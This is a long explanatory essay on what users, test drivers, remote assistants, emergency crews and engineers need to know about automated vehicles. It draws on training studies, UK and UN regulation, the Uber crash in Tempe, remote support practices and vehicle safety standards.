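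Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, compared 48 matched pairs of drivers online. Everyone read a nine-page owner's manual. One driver in each pair also watched 20 clips of real roads, decided whether it would be safe to switch the system on in each, and read an explanation of the right answer. On a similar test afterwards, without explanations, the manual-only group's average score rose from 11.1 to 13.9 out of 20, while the other group's rose from 9.8 to 17.8. Trust in automation fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

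The right answer was "not safe" in 17 of the 20 clips. A driver who had learned only to say no every time would have scored 17, so those high scores barely distinguish good judgment from blanket refusal.

The second study helps to settle this because it measured what drivers did. *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) randomly assigned 45 drivers to no training, the manual, or a package built around the online clips. The package added a memory aid, RUDPA, for recognising an alert, understanding it, deciding, preparing and acting. Each driver then faced five motorway scenes in a simulator. The car always offered to drive, even where it should not have, and the driver had two minutes to accept or decline.

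| Scene | Should the driver switch it on? | Wrong decisions, no training (of 15) | Wrong decisions, manual (of 15) | Wrong decisions, training package (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | Yes | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Busy motorway | Yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Potholes | No | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Debris | No | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Glare | No | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Drivers with the training package nearly always switched the system on when it was safe, so they had not simply learned to leave it off. But overall they made no better decisions than drivers who read the manual, which took most people about 15 minutes, compared with 45 for the training. The trained drivers did find the decisions less mentally demanding and gave fuller reasons for them. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

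Nearly all the benefit of teaching came from the glare scene. Several untrained drivers reasoned, in one participant's words, "if I can see, so can the automation", and either form of teaching corrected most of this reasoning. Neither helped much with potholes. None of the ten drivers who got the pothole scene wrong after receiving the training package mentioned the road surface, so they may have known the rule but never noticed the potholes.

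Merriman and colleagues defend this training as a backup because a car may not recognise every unsafe condition in which it should refuse to drive. That seems right, and it takes the user little effort, because someone still driving is already looking at the road. But relying on it would be a mistake, since a third of the trained drivers' decisions in the unsafe scenes were wrong, even though they had just finished the lesson.

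### A first drive on the motorway

*Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025) provides the best evidence on how people learn a real Level 3 system. In the study, 29 people who had never used such a system drove on a German motorway with Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. They answered questions about the system at the start, after a short instructional video, and after the drive. The researchers scored their mental models for accuracy and completeness, meaning how much of the system the models covered.

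Participants began with a good idea of the core functions but many misconceptions about the limits. The video made their mental models more accurate and more complete, even for some limits it did not mention. The drive made the models more accurate still, but less complete, mainly because participants forgot limits they had not met on the road.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions repeatedly. But the repeated questions should also have reminded people of the limits, which if anything makes the loss more striking. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth suggest that the car should keep reminding users of rare but important constraints.

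How much forgetting matters depends on what people forget. If a user forgets that the system won't run in heavy rain, it will either not switch on or prompt the user to take over. Forgetting that the brake pedal alone does not switch the system off is worse, because the user may discover this during an emergency. As with antilock brakes, years might pass before that happens. A user who takes over at the same exit every evening gets plenty of practice responding to planned requests, but that routine doesn't include sudden ones.

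### When the person in the driving seat is not the driver

Regulation 157 leaves it to national traffic law to decide whether a user may watch a film. Britain addresses this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which creates the role of **user-in-charge**, a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it, because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged.

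The user-in-charge is immune from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorities hold responsible the company that put it forward for authorisation. The user-in-charge keeps the driver's other duties, such as having insurance, and must be fit and qualified to drive.

When the car issues what the Act calls a transition demand, the user-in-charge has a set period to take control. The immunity ends when that period does, whether or not they have touched the wheel. To be authorised, a car must allow enough time for a person to prepare and take over, and must deal safely with somebody who doesn't respond. A user who sleeps through the request may therefore be physically safe in a car that is stopping by itself but still be legally exposed. This is probably harder to guess from using the car than anything else a user-in-charge has to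 know.

Nobody can be a user-in-charge until ministers bring these provisions into force and authorise a vehicle. In June 2025 the government said it was aiming to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, and that December it asked for evidence on the detailed rules still to be written.

The UN rules tell manufacturers what the car must show when it asks the user to take over, how long it must wait and what it must do if nobody responds. They do not determine whether the user is guilty of an offence. Neither does UN Regulation 185, the broader 2026 regulation on automated driving systems, since it too sets conditions for approving vehicles. A lane-keeping system may in future come under either regulation. UNECE's *UN R157* (2026) proposes that the older regulation should not apply to a system already approved under the newer one. Owners are unlikely to know which regulation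 their car meets, and they don't need to. They do need to know the traffic law, because the user's duties can change completely when the car crosses a border, even if its signals stay the same.

### What is left for a passenger

Nobody has to take over in a driverless taxi, so the passenger can be drunk, asleep or twelve years old without making the driving less safe. The European Union approves the automated driving systems of such vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which requires evidence that the design is safe but no test of the passenger.

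A passenger needs to know only how to open the doors, ask the car to stop, and reach a person who can help. Passengers can learn almost all of this when they need it, from a sign next to the button. The exception is how to get out in an emergency. If there is smoke in the cabin and the power has failed, a passenger has no time to search for the manual door release, and there is no driver to point to it as there would be in an ordinary taxi.

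Asking the car to stop also takes a little judgment. A passenger who feels ill on a motorway may want it to stop immediately, even though the safest place is a kilometre further on. The passenger needs to understand only that, when asked to stop, the car looks for a safe place instead of braking immediately.

If a privately owned Level 4 car also has a steering wheel and ordinary driving modes, its owner is a passenger for part of the journey and a driver for the rest. The owner needs to know everything a driver needs to know, and also which role they are in at any given moment.

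### Mistaking one mode for another

Researchers call a mistake about this **mode confusion**. Its consequences depend heavily on which way the user is wrong.

| Mode in use | What the user believes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | It is Level 3 | The user looks away while still being the driver |
| Level 3 | It is Level 2 | The user watches the road unnecessarily |
| Level 3 | It is Level 4 | The user falls asleep, and a takeover request goes unanswered |
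| Manual driving | Some assistance is on | Nobody is steering |

Only the second mistake is harmless. The car can catch the third, but slowly. Under Regulation 157, the car could take 30 seconds to warn a sleeping user, another 15 to issue a takeover request, and 10 more to begin stopping. At 110 km/h it covers about 1.7 kilometres in that time, but the delay is less alarming than it sounds because the system is still driving.

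The first mistake is the dangerous one, because Level 2 gaze monitoring may warn the user too late. It is also easy to make in a car whose Level 2 system allows hands-off driving, because the steering wheel moves by itself in both modes and on most days nothing happens that would reveal the difference.

Regulation 157 is meant to prevent the last mistake. The Level 3 system has its own status symbol, which must include a signal the user can easily notice at the edge of their vision. Switching the system off by hand takes a deliberate action, such as a double press, and the car must make sure the user has control of the steering. The car also sounds a warning unless the user has just responded to a request that included one. When the system switches off, the car may not drop into another mode that continuously steers or controls speed, so the user takes back all of the driving and does not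 have to work out which part the car is still doing.

### Whether users need to know less as the car does more

The knowledge a user needs does not seem to fall steadily as automation increases. Ordinary cruise control requires one rule, and Level 2 requires that rule plus the discipline to keep believing it after months of experience that seem to contradict it. At Level 3, the user no longer has to anticipate what the sensors will miss, but must recognise a takeover request, follow a procedure within seconds and know the legal deadline. The user needs to know very little only when the car can no longer hand the driving back.

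The research gives this pattern some support but does not establish it. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, by Manser, Campbell and colleagues, 48 people used simulated Level 3 and Level 4 systems, each on two drives. Their mental models were more accurate for Level 4, as one would expect if Level 3 requires more of its users. But the researchers had programmed the Level 3 car to behave worse. It wandered where the lane markings were dirty and drove too close behind a motorcycle, while the Level 4 car handled both situations. Participants may therefore have found the Level 3 car harder to understand because it was erratic, rather than because of its level.

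That Level 3 car would also have needed a user who knew more than Regulation 157 assumes. On a curve with degraded markings, it kept going straight until somebody took over, and in one version its display stayed green with no warning. SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not guarantee that the car can always bring itself to a safe stop, whereas the UN regulation requires it to attempt one when the user fails to respond. Users of different Level 3 systems can therefore need to do quite different things.

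The Southampton system was labeled Level 4, yet its users had to judge speed, road type, weather, surface and bends before switching it on, a longer list than many Level 2 drivers ever learn. The level number is therefore a poor guide to how much a user must know. A better guide is whether the car can ever require the person to drive, and whether the car or the person must check that it is operating within its limits.

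## Operating driverless cars: test drivers, remote staff and emergency crews

A passenger can sleep in a driverless taxi because other people deal with whatever its software cannot handle. During development, a test driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. Once the car runs without a test driver, staff in a control room answer its requests for help. Police and firefighters don't work for the taxi company, but they may have to stop or move its cars at crashes and fires. Few of these people helped build the software.

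The test driver's job resembles supervising a Level 2 car, except that everyone involved expects a system in development to make mistakes, which ought to help.

### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, using an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed and installed. A 44-year-old test driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

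| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Path it predicted for her | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | It continued at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the left lane by turns | No response |
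| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
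| 0.02 | n/a | n/a | The operator took hold of the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the woman in good time, about 107 metres away, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, which it discarded every time it changed the object's classification. As she walked steadily across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along the next lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crossing only after tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

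Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited for one second. During that second, it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but got no warning that the delay had begun. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

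A rough calculation suggests that the limit on how quickly braking could build up made more difference than the one-second wait. When the wait began, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had started braking at once, within both of Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

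The Volvo had left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system switched on and no reaction from the driver. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic.

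### What the operator knew

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

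Uber's training programme lasted at least three weeks. Trainees first learned company policy and how to handle the car. They then practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which stepped into the road where there was no crossing, and learned about the system's limitations. They had to pass a written test and a driving test before going out on public roads with a mentor. The operator had since completed the Tempe route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

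The NTSB concluded that she understood how the system operated and that her knowledge of it was not a factor in the crash. That conclusion is about the system in general, so she may not have known about the one-second wait or that the Volvo's emergency braking was off. If she didn't, she may have thought the car had a backup that it lacked, which would have made looking at the phone seem less dangerous than it was.

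Even so, those two facts would have added little to what Uber had already told her to do. Operators had to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and step in to avoid a collision. These instructions were a stricter form of the worst-case rule for Level 2 drivers. Knowing about a silent one-second wait helps only an operator who is already watching the road.

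The operator's job is much easier with a warning, as an earlier event on the same trip shows. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The only alert for the crash itself came 0.2 seconds before impact. NTSB attributes her long distraction to **automation complacency**, which is much the same as overreliance in Level 2 drivers, and cites research in which the less often failures happened, the worse people were at noticing them. The operator had been given a rule, had practised it and had passed a test on it, but she needed somebody to check that she was still following it after 73 trips.

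### The people who removed the other protections

Uber could have checked on its operators, because it had cameras pointing at them. Supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

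Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other noting the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more test cars. Uber had an understandable reason for this change, as it did for switching off the Volvo's braking and for suppressing emergency braking. But each of the three decisions made the car's safety depend more on one person's attention, so somebody needed to consider them together.

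Mechanism knowledge was needed here. A person who knew how the software discarded tracking history, how it limited braking and how often operators picked up their phones could have seen that almost nothing was left to protect a pedestrian at night. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled those duties, without experience in safety management. The company employed people with the understanding that the tracing condition requires, but it had not made any of them answerable for the combined result.

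The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

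Arizona required very little of Uber. When the company began testing there, the state's main condition was that someone inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. An order on 1 March 2018 required a written safety statement only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber was exempt because it had an operator on board, but the state did not ask how the company trained or supervised that operator. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review it before granting a permit.

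When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber's software no longer delayed braking, and it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. The company also expanded its training, but most of these changes made the car depend less on what the operator had learned.

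### What test drivers need now

Rules on test driving still cover the car in more detail than the person in it. California overhauled its regulations on 28 April 2026. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. Light vehicles need 50,000 miles of testing in each phase, and heavy ones need 500,000.

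Mileage is weak evidence that test drivers are paying attention. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven its 11.2-mile route in Tempe about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Over that distance, the company had many chances to notice that its software could not anticipate pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, though its operators routinely encountered them. The operators also had many trips on which nothing went wrong.

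Even before the Tempe crash, California required test drivers to know the technology's limitations and to complete a training programme run by the manufacturer. That is the right kind of knowledge, but Uber's programme also covered limitations, so the requirement alone would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe.

The National Transportation Safety Board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require companies to submit a safety report before testing, and to check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of the operator. NHTSA's guidance at the time was voluntary. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA's summary of its recent work, covers crash reporting, exemptions for unconventional vehicles and the start of work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, but mentions no training standard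 for test drivers.

A test driver needs some knowledge that a Level 2 owner can do without. Engineers change test software often, so the driver should hear before each shift what has changed and which protections are off. The driver also has to report odd behaviour, which at Uber included wrong reactions to situations the system should have been able to handle. Recognising those reactions requires a good knowledge of what the system can and cannot handle, but the driver can describe a strange swerve without knowing which part of the software caused it.

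### Advising a car and driving it

Once the test driver leaves the car, the remaining human help comes from a distance. The word "remote" covers very different jobs. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a British paper from October 2026 that sorts them into four groups:

- **Remote termination** disables automated driving until someone lifts the restriction.
- **Remote fleet management** means observing the vehicles without doing any of the driving.
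- **Remote assistance** gives a car information while its software goes on driving.
- **Remote driving** means that a person elsewhere does the driving.

A remote driver needs everything an ordinary driver needs, and also has to allow for delay. If the picture arrives a quarter of a second late, a car at 50 km/h is about 3.5 metres ahead of where it appears to be, and the driver's response takes more time to reach the car. The remote driver also has to know what the car will do if the connection drops.

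A remote assistant doesn't have to react within a second or two, because the car has usually stopped or slowed down before anyone replies. That makes the job easier in one respect, but it is hard for the assistant to know what the car will do with the answer.

### One request for help

In a hypothetical example, a driverless taxi comes up behind a fire engine standing in its lane on a two-way city street. The software has detected the fire engine and stopped the taxi, but cannot determine whether the fire engine is waiting in traffic or will be there for an hour.

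1. The car sends the control room live camera pictures, a map and a proposed path that crosses the centre line and passes the fire engine.
2. The assistant sees an empty lane beside the fire engine. The fire engine hides whatever is in front of it, and the pictures may not show a firefighter's hand signal clearly.
3. The assistant can approve the path, choose another one or tell the car to wait.
4. If the assistant approves, the software still chooses the moment and the speed, checks for oncoming traffic, and stops if somebody steps out.

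The software still protects against many of the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant overlooks an approaching van, the car should detect it and wait. But the car requested help with something it could not judge itself, so it has little against which to check the assistant's answer. Suppose firefighters are about to run a hose across the empty lane. An assistant might approve the path because the lane looks clear, without considering whether anyone wants traffic there at all. The car may then drive into the scene without breaking any rule in its software.

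Something similar happened on a real street in January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus. A clear view of the signals would have helped the assistant avoid this mistake, as would knowing that the answer could let the car proceed and having permission to say "I can't tell". The assistant didn't need to know how a neural network recognises a bus.

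A remote assistant therefore needs to understand one narrow part of the software, which is how it uses each possible answer. Pressing the button for "The lane is clear" might let the software evaluate whether to go, or it might remove the lane from the software's list of possible hazards, which is a very different instruction. The manufacturer can teach this in a few sentences, or word the buttons so that nobody has to learn it.

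Remote assistance is also a poor defence against the kind of error that killed the woman in Tempe. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, but these changes did not trigger an alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a remote assistant to help. To prevent such a crash, the software would have to detect the problem early enough to stop the car and request help.

### How many cars per person

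Waymo says its remote staff advise its cars but do not drive them. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. Some of the assistants worked in the Philippines. The company said that its assistants hold driving licences, and that those in the Philippines may hold Philippine ones.

With about 43 cars for each assistant, nobody can watch every car continuously. The ratio is reasonable if requests are rare, short and spread out, but less so if a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars need help at once. Even if the assistants answered every request correctly, some cars might still be left blocking junctions. The British paper on remote support suggests considering new requirements for how a car performs when expected remote help does not arrive.

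Distance between remote staff and the car adds some delay to the connection, but this matters much less for advising a stationary car than it would for remote driving. Local knowledge probably matters more. Someone who learned to drive in Manila may never have had to stop for an American school bus, and would have to learn that rule for the job. Even staff with a local driving licence can answer incorrectly if the information on the screen is poor or the question is badly worded.

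### Three ways to define the job

Germany, the European Union and California have each put roles like these into law, and they differ in what they regulate most closely.

| | Germany | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Technical supervisor | On-board operator or remote intervention operator | Remote driver or remote assistant |
| Does this person drive? | No | No | The remote driver does |
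| Main powers | Approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the system | Confirm a manoeuvre, request a safe stop or deactivate the system | Drive or assist, depending on the role |
| What the law specifies about the person | An engineering qualification and training from the manufacturer | The definitions specify powers, not qualifications | Licence qualifications, permits and training |

Germany has the most demanding entry requirement. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act created the **technical supervisor**, who can deactivate a driverless car and approve manoeuvres for it remotely. The supervisor must also assess the signals the car sends about its condition and contact the passengers when it stops itself. A 2022 ordinance requires a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. The supervisor must also complete training from the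 manufacturer.

The engineering requirement makes some sense for assessing a fault. If one of a car's two braking circuits has lost pressure, an engineer is better placed to judge whether the car should go any further. The requirement makes less sense for dealing with a fire engine, because a mechanical engineering degree does not teach what a firefighter's raised hand means or how a particular car will use the answer "clear". The manufacturer's training is more useful for that, and a former bus driver who had completed it might do better than an engineer who had not.

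A company could have trained assistants answer questions about traffic and keep an engineer on call for faults. The engineer would have time to apply knowledge of how the system works, because a car with a possible fault in its brake circuit can stay where it is until someone has checked it.

The 2022 text of the European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles defines more carefully what operators may do. An on-board operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is stationary, or ask the system to begin a safe stop. Once the car has stopped, the operator may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A remote intervention operator may do the same from outside the car if it is safe. The system keeps driving in every case, which limits the harm an operator's misunderstanding can cause. At 6 km/h, a car takes 12 seconds to travel 20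 metres, which gives people on the street time to notice that it is moving.

A manufacturer applying for EU approval must describe when the car will request help from an operator and how the operator and the system interact. The authority can therefore examine the wording of these requests as well as the sensors. The regulation also lets member states regulate the safe operation of these vehicles in traffic, so operators may have to follow national rules as well as the regulation's definitions.

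California's rules cover remote driving, which the EU definitions exclude from their operators' role. The new rules set licensing qualifications, and permit and training requirements, for remote drivers and assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the wider package the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in April 2018.

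According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA has listed remote assistance and emergency responders as possible chapters in its updated voluntary federal guidance, and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027.

### When firefighters meet a driverless car

Firefighters have less time than test drivers or remote staff to learn how a driverless car works, and more urgent reasons to intervene. In January 2023, a driverless Cruise car drove into the scene of a fire in San Francisco. Firefighters tried to keep it from driving over their hoses and, according to the city's transport authorities, succeeded only after breaking a front window.

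With an ordinary car, a firefighter would have shouted at the driver. Here the crew had no reliable way to keep the car where it was. It isn't clear whether they hadn't learned a method that existed or the company hadn't provided one that worked quickly enough. Training would have helped only in the first case.

Emergency crews need mostly operating knowledge, and it covers four jobs:

- **Recognising** whether the software is driving, because an empty car at the kerb may be about to pull out.
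- **Holding** the car still while people work around it.
- **Moving** it, or getting the company to move it, when it blocks a road or a hydrant.
- **Disabling** it after a crash, including cutting the power safely in a car with a high-voltage battery.

A crew may encounter cars from several companies in one shift. If each company uses a different switch in a different place, even a well-trained firefighter will sometimes reach for the wrong one, so a common design would probably help more than another training video. Japan has proposed one small step, a lamp on the front and rear of a car to show that software is driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the proposal cites surveys in four countries in which about 70 percent of respondents supported making automated driving visible from outside. Even with the lamp, a firefighter would still need a way to stop the car.

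Since 2018, Arizona has told developers and state agencies to teach police and other emergency crews how to deal with automated vehicles. California now puts more of the responsibility on the companies. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* notes that the state's emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Manufacturers must maintain a dedicated line for emergency officials, who can declare an area off limits. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says manufacturers must then direct their fleets to leave or avoid that area for as long as the official specifies.

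An official can order driverless taxis to stay away from a fire without knowing how the cars plan their routes. The order would keep more taxis from arriving, but it is less useful against one that is already there and may be a few metres from the hose. State law gives the manufacturer two minutes to pass the instruction on to its fleet, and a car moving at only 6 km/h covers 200 metres in that time, so someone standing beside the car still needs a control that works at once.

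Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that police can now cite a company for a moving violation even when its car has no human driver. A citation doesn't clear a blocked road, but it may reach someone at the company who can change the software.

### Knowledge without the power to act

The test operator in Tempe and the remote assistant in Austin needed to know the software's limits, in a form they could use in the time available, and their companies needed to check that they were using that knowledge. Test drivers and remote assistants are sometimes blamed for knowing too little about the software, but more lessons on sensors or neural networks would not have addressed the immediate problem in either case.

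People who understand how the software works can notice dangers that their training doesn't cover. An operator who knew that the software forgot an object's history whenever it changed the label might have realised that it would handle a person wheeling a bicycle especially badly. Some test drivers should probably have that knowledge, because their job includes finding faults. But it would be most useful to an engineer or a manager, who could fix the software or keep the cars off roads where people cross at night.

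The operator in Tempe could take control of her own car at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a knob. If she had noticed a pattern of failures, she could only have reported it and hoped that somebody acted. After the crash, Uber introduced a procedure that let any employee raise a safety concern and request that testing stop. A request is weaker than a right to stop the tests, and it works only if the person who receives it understands the software well enough to recognise a serious warning.

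## Building and changing the software

When a test driver reports that the car keeps misjudging people with bicycles, somebody at the company has to work out why. No single engineer can follow the software from the cameras to the brakes, because some of it is too long for one person to read, some comes from suppliers, and nobody can read the trained networks. Each engineer understands a part, and the company has to make sure that no dangerous fact goes unnoticed because it lies outside everyone's part.

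The table divides the knowledge by role, for a car that has to stop for a fire engine in its lane.

| Role | Has to decide | Has to know | Can leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| System architect | Which part of the software must catch which failure | What each part assumes about the others, such as how far away perception recognises a stopped vehicle | How to train a network |
| Perception and machine-learning engineer | Whether a network is good enough to hand over | The training data, the error rates in each condition and the known failures | How the brakes work |
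| Safety engineer | Which errors could hurt somebody, and what will limit the harm | The hazards, the standards and the ways in which several parts can fail together | How to write the code |
| Test engineer | What to test next, and how much a pass is worth | Statistics, traffic situations and the differences between a simulator and a road | Why the network made an error |
| Manager who signs the release | Whether the car may go out, and on which roads | What the evidence supports, who disagrees and which protections are off | Nearly all of the code |

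The architect's job exists because of cases like that of the two engineers on separate teams, one of whom knew the software's recognition distance and the other the car's stopping distance. The architect has to collect such numbers from every team, compare them, and notice when one changes.

The manager needs the least technical detail but has to judge the quality of what the others report. For example, a report of "no missed vehicles at night" may mean that the software detected every vehicle, or that the test cars hardly ever drove at night. The manager has to know which is true to understand what they are signing.

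### Code that people can read and networks that they cannot

In a hand-written module that decides when to brake, one requirement might be that the car brakes when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a safe distance. One function calculates that distance, a test checks the function, and a record links the requirement, the function and the test. If the car brakes late, an engineer can replay the recorded inputs, find the line that produced the wrong number and look up the requirement behind it. Uber's one-second braking delay could be traced in this way, which didn't make it safe but meant the company knew exactly what to remove.

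A trained network has no line of code for recognising fire engines. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a driving model with up to 7 billion adjustable numbers. An engineer reading one number per second would need about 220 years to read them all, and still wouldn't know whether the model recognises a fire engine, because each number plays a small part in many outputs.

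*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the change from hand-written code to trained networks as a move from explicit assumptions to implicit ones. Programmers who write code by hand can state what they assume about the road. A trained network picks up many of its assumptions from the training data, where they may go unnoticed. If every fire engine in the training images had its lights flashing, the network may rely on flashing lights to recognize one.

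Engineers do have some ways of looking inside the network. In ITF's terms, they hope to find **interpretability**, which means that people can assign meanings to elements or features of the system, and **explainability**, which means that the system can express the important factors behind a result in a way that people understand. A heat map showing which parts of a picture most influenced the output offers a little explainability. If the flashing lights stand out on the map, an engineer has good reason to suspect them, but still has to test the network on fire engines with their lights off.

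Since engineers can't trace a network's output to a line of code, they have to know what is in the training data and what is missing from it. They also need a separate error rate for each condition, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Condition | Stopped vehicles in the test | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 90,000 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
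| Rain, daylight | 9,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rain, night | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 |
| All conditions | 100,000 | 38 | About 1 in 2,600 |

Engineers should also keep a list of known failures, and somebody has to judge which are dangerous. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a recorded case in which software missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. Avoiding a collision by braking alone would have required a deceleration of 10 m/s², the highest value on the scale, but a gentle lane change would also have avoided it. Whether the miss was dangerous therefore depends partly on whether the next lane was free, which a perception engineer counting errors may not have checked. *The missing link* (2021) proposes sorting errors into patterns, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres, to focus a safety argument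 on the hazardous ones.

Engineers can also add a **runtime monitor**, a separate program that watches for signs of trouble while the car is driving. Some monitors compare what the cameras see with the training data and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. This helps in a snowstorm if the network was trained only on dry roads. It is less useful if the network misses an ordinary-looking fire engine on a sunny day, because the network can make mistakes even in familiar scenes. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) adds that a monitor simpler than the system it checks can catch only some of that system's errors. A more complex monitor might catch more, but engineers would have trouble understanding it.

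### Hazards, requirements and tests

Four standards organise the safety work. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how two of them divide the possible causes of harm: ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic failures, including software faults, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to trained components. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires an argument that the whole vehicle is safe.

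If a car hits a fire engine because its radar lost power, the cause falls under ISO 26262. If the radar worked but the software discarded echoes from stationary objects, the cause falls under ISO 21448. If the training data contained too few fire engines, ISO/PAS 8800 is the most useful standard. A company that used only ISO 26262 could miss the other two causes.

| Step | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
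|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Rate the harm that a fault could cause | Find conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously | Find errors in trained components that could contribute | Look for hazards across the vehicle's whole life and surroundings |
| Requirements | Set safety goals and trace them down to hardware and software | Say how much remaining risk is acceptable, and improve or restrict the function | Set requirements for the data and the network's performance | State the claims that the company must support |
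| Validation | Test the requirements and the response to faults | Test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones | Test on data kept apart from the training data | Show why the evidence supports the claims |
| Safety case | Argue that the safety goals are met | Argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | Argue that the trained component is safe enough for its use | Argue for the whole vehicle and have an independent assessor check the case |

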